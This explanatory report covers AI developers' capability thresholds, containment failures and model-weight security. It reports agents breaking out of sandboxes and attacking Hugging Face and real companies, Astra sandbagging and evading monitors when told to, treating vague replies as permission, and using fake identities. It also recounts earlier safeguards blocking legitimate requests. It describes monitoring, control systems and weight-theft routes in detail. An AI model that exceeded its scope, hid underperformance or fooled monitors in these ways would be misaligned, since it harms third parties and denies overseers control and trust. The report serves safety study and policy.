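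Epoch AI examined AI companies' biology tests and found that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the tests could provide only limited evidence and their results made the danger plausible. Here an outsider is applying the rule-out approach, which depends on the possible harm being severe enough that a plausible danger justifies precaution.

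OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses software to complete tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology. It also said that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it had published its plans for stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts.

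In February 2026 OpenAI applied the same approach to computer security when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A model is rated High in this field if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI again said it lacked definitive proof that the model reached this level. Its tests for the High level included practice break-ins, in which the model must recover hidden text, and CVE-Bench, which uses known software flaws. OpenAI has since retired both tests because newer models score too close to the maximum.

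In all three cases, the developer had evidence of growing skill but no demonstration of the harm its threshold described. OpenAI started from the same position with Astra but then obtained much more direct evidence.

### Astra from "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for computer security if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra defences, so a single flaw is usually not enough to take control of them.

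In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, showed large gains in Astra's coding and security skills. On the evening of August 6, OpenAI decided it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It tightened its internal controls before it finished testing.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was less informative than it looked. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and gives credit for each step towards taking control. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But in one task, OpenAI saw it fail to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recall a different published flaw and exploit that instead.

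OpenAI's replacement set contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to the table in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's score was much lower than on the original benchmark, but still more than three times Sol's. Prior exposure also can't explain the two zero-days Astra found and used in the process, since nobody had published them.

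The tests by OpenAI's experts came closest to the definition of Critical. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it did so in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1.

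An outside evaluation supports the size of the advance but suggests limits on what Astra can break into. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber skills, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

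OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have given Astra more time or better tools. Even so, the definition refers to "many" systems, and the two successes involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had far better evidence for this designation than for its two earlier ones, but it still had to judge how far those successes would generalize.

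### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological danger. A model has CB-1 capabilities, as Anthropic defined them for Mythos Preview, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This level concerns weapons that people already know how to make. A model reaches CB-2 if it can effectively replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons.

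A model at CB-1 could enable a wider range of people to attempt an attack, while one at CB-2 could enable attacks for which nobody has prepared a defence. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. In its July 2026 assessment, the company treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it reached the same finding for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

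Anthropic has become less sure that its strongest models fall below CB-2. In June 2026 it called the judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, "with some uncertainty". A strict rule-out policy might have required stronger protection at that point. But Anthropic's current policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds, and the company kept its existing biological safeguards.

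The wording of the threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In version 3.3 of the policy, the test is whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to reach, because a model could greatly speed up a team of competent experts without being able to replace the best ones.

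Outside reviewers at MCNAIR examined the judgment on Mythos 5.1 and urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May. Earlier in the year, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3, but thought Anthropic's process for such decisions was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

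### A laboratory trial that left the question open

Epoch AI had suggested that settling the dispute about biology tests would probably take studies of people doing physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest such trial so far, the study of 153 novices that Chan and colleagues cite. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training but no scientific instruction, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

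Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a safe substitute in place of a dangerous virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

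After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined results across all the tasks. They estimated that access to models made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. This is evidence against a very large average effect for these novices with these models, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

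Other results suggest some benefit. A larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and people with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices learned manual techniques better by watching them.

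The trial can't show that models are safe, even for novices. Participants attempted separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, so the researchers did not measure whether someone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. This made the trial easier than a real attempt, but other features may understate the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and a determined attacker might practise far longer. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

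The participants also used models that newer ones have since surpassed, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added near the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

### Models that hold back or recognize a test

All of these estimates assume the model does its best. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could make its developer think weaker safeguards are enough. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this by telling it to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, then had a separate automatic monitor read its written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's attempts, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a set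 of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's attempts.

OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This is evidence that Astra can hide underperformance, but not that it does so unprompted. When OpenAI told the model to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught about as many cases as when the model hadn't been told about it. Still, a developer can no longer treat innocent-looking reasoning as good evidence that a low score is genuine. The same system card reports another reason for caution. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take people around 31 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems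 in training.

A model can recognize a test without holding back on it. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Such awareness makes least reliable the tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it leaves its assigned task to attack another system, because a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. Awareness affects a test of skill only if the model responds by holding back.

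Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, can only lower a model's score. It is therefore no reason to doubt the result when Astra breaks into a hardened browser, but it is one possible explanation when Astra fails a biology test. Testers can reduce this doubt by training a copy of the model on the task, which may recover hidden skill, or by checking whether its score is far below its scores on related tasks. They can't rule out sandbagging completely, so a developer that relies on a failed test to justify weaker protection should have other evidence as well.

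### Whether precaution is marketing or becomes permanent

Some critics suspect that companies call their models dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave this suspicion some support. It presented the model's 100% score on ExploitBench as an achievement, although the system card published the same day warned that training on past flaws may have inflated the score.

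However, a commercial motive doesn't make a designation wrong. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to its most advanced security functions, both of which cost it business in the short term. Irregular's tests also give outsiders evidence of the advance that doesn't depend on OpenAI's marketing. The suspicion is harder to dismiss in biology, where the public has to rely on indirect tests and the company's own interpretation of them.

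The complaint that precaution tends to become permanent has more evidence behind it. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Less than a year later, it judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it no longer had a reason to relax the protections on its strongest models. OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025 and was still calling the designation precautionary for Astra in September 2026, after fourteen months of further testing that had neither confirmed the danger nor ruled it out.

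Keeping precautions in place for a long time may be reasonable, because the models kept improving while the tests remained inconclusive. But a developer can't keep calling a restriction temporary unless it pays for the studies that could justify lifting it. For biology, that means laboratory trials that use current models and have enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

A developer can also keep a precaution in place while making it less disruptive to legitimate users. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in computer security and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that's right, many of the earlier blocks stopped legitimate users without improving safety.

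## Restricting a model inside the company before release

A developer that decides to treat a model as dangerous has to restrict access for its own staff and testers before it restricts access for customers. Customers get a version with safeguards, but testers often use one with the safeguards reduced or switched off. Testers also give the model tools, set it tasks that reward persistence, and run it thousands of times. The riskiest version of a model therefore exists only inside the company and at its testing partners, often long before release.

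Removing the safeguards can greatly change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model tries to break into surrounding systems during a cyber evaluation. Running the model with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had not applied those protections to the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

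### The Hugging Face incident

The attack came mainly from a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release. Many copies were working as agents on the ExploitGym evaluation, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that should have had no internet access. The agents exploited flaws that OpenAI did not know about while looking for answers to tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Earlier training had probably made the agents more likely to cheat, since OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had reinforced them.

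The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or customer data.

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to recognize the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, but the leaders handling it didn't know how significant the earlier signs were and let evaluations resume. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. A security alert led OpenAI staff to the agents only on July 19. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,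 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate with hindsight, having used the incident to improve its monitoring techniques. An alert also might not have been enough, because nobody had acted effectively on what the internal team saw in May.

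Outside scrutiny of those early warnings was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13.

### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the test environments. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, so the model could get online without breaking out of the test environment.

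In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

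The earliest of these incidents was from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two affected organizations it could reach at first had not noticed anything either. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

On July 30 Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as intended. It revised that view in September. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified finishing the task. It still held that isolating the test networks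 would have prevented all four incidents. But fixing only the network does not change how a model will behave if the network fails again.

### What OpenAI's controls for Astra prevent

OpenAI announced stricter internal controls for Astra on August 7 and gave more detail over the following month.

Isolated test environments separate the code that a model writes or runs from other systems. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable services that environments had shared, which leaves agents fewer ways to reach one another or a common target.

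Limits on network and tool access reduce the damage if isolation fails. OpenAI designed its network so that breaking into one job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

Encrypting checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, makes a stolen copy useless to anyone without the key. Encryption does not stop an agent from misbehaving, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

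Monitoring is meant to catch what gets past these barriers. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems, which search the model's actions and written reasoning for unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. For Astra, it covers all use with tools.

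There is evidence that a capable model can evade this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. At Anthropic, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

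A company can require a model to pass an alignment check before giving it access to internal code and systems. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that still triggers some flags needs the other controls as well.

Finally, OpenAI halted Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. Otherwise, the riskiest jobs could have continued under the old rules while engineers upgraded their environments. On August 18, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

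### The training pauses

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which models practise scored tasks, of its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety concerns.

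OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. During the pause, it did smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. It also worked on isolation, network controls, wider monitoring, and stronger alignment training and thresholds. OpenAI says it restarted the large run after setting new safety and security requirements for the training environment. It did not give the thresholds or test results when it announced the restart, so outsiders could not judge by what margin the run had met the requirements.

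According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halted internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In April, before it discovered the incidents, it had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

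OpenAI's August safeguards did not prevent another escape. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for stopping it failed. OpenAI paused training of its latest models several days later. The announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

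Training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI says its monitor detected the September escape, which isolation had failed to prevent. It has since built a central system called Control Room, and every research job needs the system's permission before its model can produce an answer. Staff or the monitor can order a job to stop, and it stops within 35 seconds. This is much faster than waiting for staff to investigate an alert, though someone or something still has to notice the problem. Frontier research models also stop if Control Room itself breaks down. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough.

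### Two tests of Astra with opposite results

OpenAI's ExploitGym simulation suggested that Astra was much safer than its predecessor. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes an AI Security Institute simulation in which Astra completed a supply-chain attack more often than its predecessor did. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people use.

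| | OpenAI's test | AI Security Institute's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Off-limits target | Infrastructure around a difficult task | Open-source software outside the scope of a security test |
| What the figures count | Attempts | Completed attacks |
| Safeguards | Observing but not blocking | Cyber classifiers off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| Astra | None | 29.2% |

The safeguards are unlikely to explain the difference, since they did not block the model in either test. Astra's greater skill could explain some of it, because the institute counts completed attacks, and a model that tries just as often but succeeds more will have a higher count. But the institute also saw more unsanctioned activity of several kinds from Astra, including using fake identities to deceive developers.

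The two tests also offered different shortcuts. OpenAI was training its models to avoid the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, so Astra may have learned to avoid that shortcut without learning to stay within limits in general.

Unclear instructions probably also contributed. When the institute rewrote them to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. Astra often asked for permission first, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. In a separate OpenAI test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's clear refusal. Astra may therefore obey clear refusals but treat vague answers as permission.

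The model could also have recognized either test as artificial. That might have made it behave well in OpenAI's test and recklessly in the institute's, where it could have assumed nobody would be hurt. The institute considers this the main limitation of its results, though it thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

No one has tested these explanations by changing one condition at a time between the two set-ups. The published accounts also don't establish whether both organizations tested the same snapshot of Astra. OpenAI reported no attempts, but its launch announcement didn't give the number of runs, so readers can't use it to calculate how high the true rate might be. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although the system card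 included them.

A developer deciding how to contain Astra should plan for the worse result, because a good score in one situation doesn't make up for a bad one in another. Isolating a well-behaved model also does little harm compared with a real attack. Anthropic found a similar problem in its newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time.

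### Conditions for outside testers

Outside testers can find problems that a developer misses, but they need access to models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, cyber evaluations should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model's interface, and the access keys should stay outside the sandbox. The tester should verify this setup before every evaluation.

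The tester should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester should check that each task has a solution, because an agent that cannot find one may look for one outside the test environment. The model's instructions should name the permitted targets and actions, and should state limits as commands, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may mislead the model. A monitor given the permitted scope should end the exercise and alert a person if the model goes beyond it.

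The incidents also suggest that the developer and tester should agree in writing on who checks the network, who can stop a run, and how quickly each must report a problem to the other and to any affected outsider. They suggest, too, that the tester should normally use the model through the developer's servers instead of receiving the weights, so that the developer can cut off access.

Closing the internet connection makes some tests less realistic, so a model may seem less capable than it is. The AI Security Institute deliberately left the connection open when it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. Agents attacked real targets, which did not surprise Willison at all given this setup. Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that the institute could not tell whether the agents knew they were acting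 in the real world. The institute has since tightened its internet controls and added live monitoring. Anthropic allows for evaluations that need the internet, but first wants to establish whether it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned scope.

### Signs that internal restriction is failing

A growing list of exceptions is an early sign that internal restrictions are weakening. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents but not the evaluations that went wrong. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI researchers often changed internal testing tools without rigorously checking the security of every change. A developer should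 therefore record each exception, name the person responsible for it and set an end date.

Shared credentials and overly broad access are another sign. If several people or agents use the same login, investigators can't easily tell who did what, and revoking it interrupts everyone who uses it. Agents in the Hugging Face attack passed working credentials to one another. Mediafax reports that staff complained that too many OpenAI employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and that the shared code store does not contain the weights.

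Late detection is easier to measure. A developer can track the time between the first sign of trouble, the first alert and the end of the activity. The developer should worry most when outsiders notice first, as Hugging Face did. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 over its testing practices, and Inc. Russia reports that the case materials mention at least 80 cyber incidents. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. It has agreed to let four outside research groups study its internal systems, though one, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.

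Misconfigured test networks have caused trouble at several organizations. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because of a testing company's configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The AI Security Institute had tightened its controls but still accidentally gave two Astra models more access to a simulated company network than it had intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This time, in a test reported in December, the institute had switched the internet off.

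## Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the safeguards on the developer's servers, and stealing a model costs far less than training one. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that generating about 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. RAND also knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023, copies of Meta's LLaMA began to spread online about a week after Meta started giving the model to approved researchers.

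### Attackers and security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the vocabulary that developers now use for this problem. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine groups: running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, undermining the access-control system, bypassing that system, using attacks specific to AI, reaching protected data or networks, entering physically, attacking through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

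Each security level is the protection needed against one class of attacker, and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Standard cloud security, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
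| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly controlled access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone near the weights, eight independent layers |

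*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the strongest class of attack to the work of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on it with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

RAND offered its lists of measures as benchmarks, not as a certification scheme. A company can adopt most of a list and still lose its weights through one gap, such as a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but the upper levels are informed guesses, because the experts disagreed deeply about what would stop the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state.

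RAND's ratings also predate the models now causing concern. In 2024, RAND treated access to large numbers of zero-days as a reason for the extra layers at SL4, which is meant to protect against state attackers. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. A developer that aims for SL3 because it expects criminals should check whether those criminals now have tools that RAND expected only states to have.

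### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer can't protect copies of the weights that it doesn't know about. A frontier model exists as training snapshots, a helpful-only version, research variants and a copy in each data centre that serves customers. Some copies may be on another organization's premises. An inventory records where each copy is, who is responsible for it and when to delete it. Software has to enforce the inventory, because thieves and hurried employees won't record the copies they make. This is one of the cheaper measures, though researchers can no longer make a copy whenever they want.

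RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified, since many teams need to work with the model.

A hardened interface is a program that lets researchers send prompts, run experiments or fine-tune a model and see the results without getting a copy of its weights. RAND recommends keeping this program small, with as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature gives an attacker something else to exploit. The restrictions mostly hinder researchers who study a model's internal workings, since they often need kinds of access that the interface doesn't yet provide.

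With two-person approval, no employee can export or decrypt the weights alone. The most reliable version splits a cryptographic key so that neither part works without the other. This stops both a dishonest employee and a hacker who has taken over one employee's account. It slows urgent repairs, and it fails if the two people collude or one approves requests without reading them. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder.

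### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored or sent between machines, but an attacker who controls the computer may be able to read the decrypted weights from its memory while the model runs. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that the computer's operating system and administrators can't read.

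The protection relies on a check called attestation. When a server starts, its chip measures the loaded software and signs the measurement with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. A separate system, which holds the decryption key for the weights, verifies the signature and checks the measurement against a list of approved software. If the signature is valid and the measurement matches, the system sends the decryption key to the protected area over an encrypted channel. If an attacker has altered the software, the measurement doesn't match and the system doesn't send the key. The chip encrypts data again before passing it to the rest of the computer.

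RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step for weight security, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of the isolation, and the commercial security guarantees excluded physical attacks on the hardware. An attacker might also leak data by running approved operations, each harmless alone, in a certain order. Confidential computing also does not help if the approved software itself can export the weights, so the developer still needs hardened interfaces.

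### Limits on outbound data

A model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a limit on how fast data can leave the network can slow theft of the weights while still letting answers through. A developer can enforce this limit with a device at the edge of the network that physically cannot send data faster than a set rate. Even an attacker who has defeated every other protection would then have to copy the weights out slowly.

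A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. An attacker would need about 44 hours to copy them out at 100 megabits a second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

A limit of one megabit a second still allows roughly 20,000 English words a second. That would be enough for a research team reading a model's answers but not for a popular public service, and agents that exchange code, images and data need even more. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

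The 185-day estimate is for an uncompressed copy leaving through a single exit. Developers often compress a model to half a byte per parameter so that it will run on smaller machines, with some loss of quality. A copy compressed this way would take about 46 days, or about 12 if the site had four exits with separate limits. Legitimate traffic uses part of the capacity, which slows the thief, but someone who carries out a drive avoids the limit altogether. The developer therefore has to limit the total across all exits and search for drives. The developer also has to recalculate for smaller models, because one with 100 billion parameters would leave in less than three weeks even at 1 megabit a second.

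Thiergart and colleagues value the limit on outgoing data because it works even when nobody notices the theft. That holds only if copying the model takes longer than the thief will wait, or longer than the model stays valuable. If copying takes less time, the developer needs monitoring that can catch the theft before it finishes. They leave each developer to work out a figure from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. They suggest that developers stay within a low limit by removing the model's written reasoning from its output or by summarizing results before sending them out. If legitimate output is nearly as large as the model, they say, the developer needs a different control.

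### Insiders and attack tests

Experts who disagreed about much else agreed with RAND that insiders were a major risk. An insider may sell the weights, give in to blackmail, or have taken the job on behalf of a foreign state. Honest employees also cause leaks through carelessness.

The SL5 Standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a detailed background disclosure, and the company also interviews people at the upper levels and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. People with more sensitive jobs have to report foreign contacts and travel, and the few who look after the weights accept restrictions on later employment. The company loses applicants because of these measures, and its staff lose some privacy. The SL5 Standard also questions how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow,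 and has no settled way to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent level.

A private company's vetting may never be good enough, since the company lacks a government's records and powers. Government vetting has also failed. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen did great damage as a spy within the FBI. Two-person approval and narrow interfaces are therefore important because they limit what someone who has passed every check can take.

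A model can act as an insider by trying to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues list this as a threat, but their first version has no measures designed specifically for it. Many of the defences against spies would also help, as would isolating test environments.

Having outsiders attack the system tests whether its defences work together. RAND recommends outside reviews from SL2 upward. At SL3, an elite external team should have a large budget and access to the designs and code, and should simulate a dishonest employee. At SL4, the team should also try to get the weights out of the system, and should include people with experience of intelligence agencies. As with capability tests, a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded.

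### Preparing for the strongest attackers

In March 2026, a non-profit task force whose members include security engineers at frontier AI companies published version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard. The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains, and builds on a NIST catalogue that many high-security organizations already follow. It covers only the measures that take longest to put in place.

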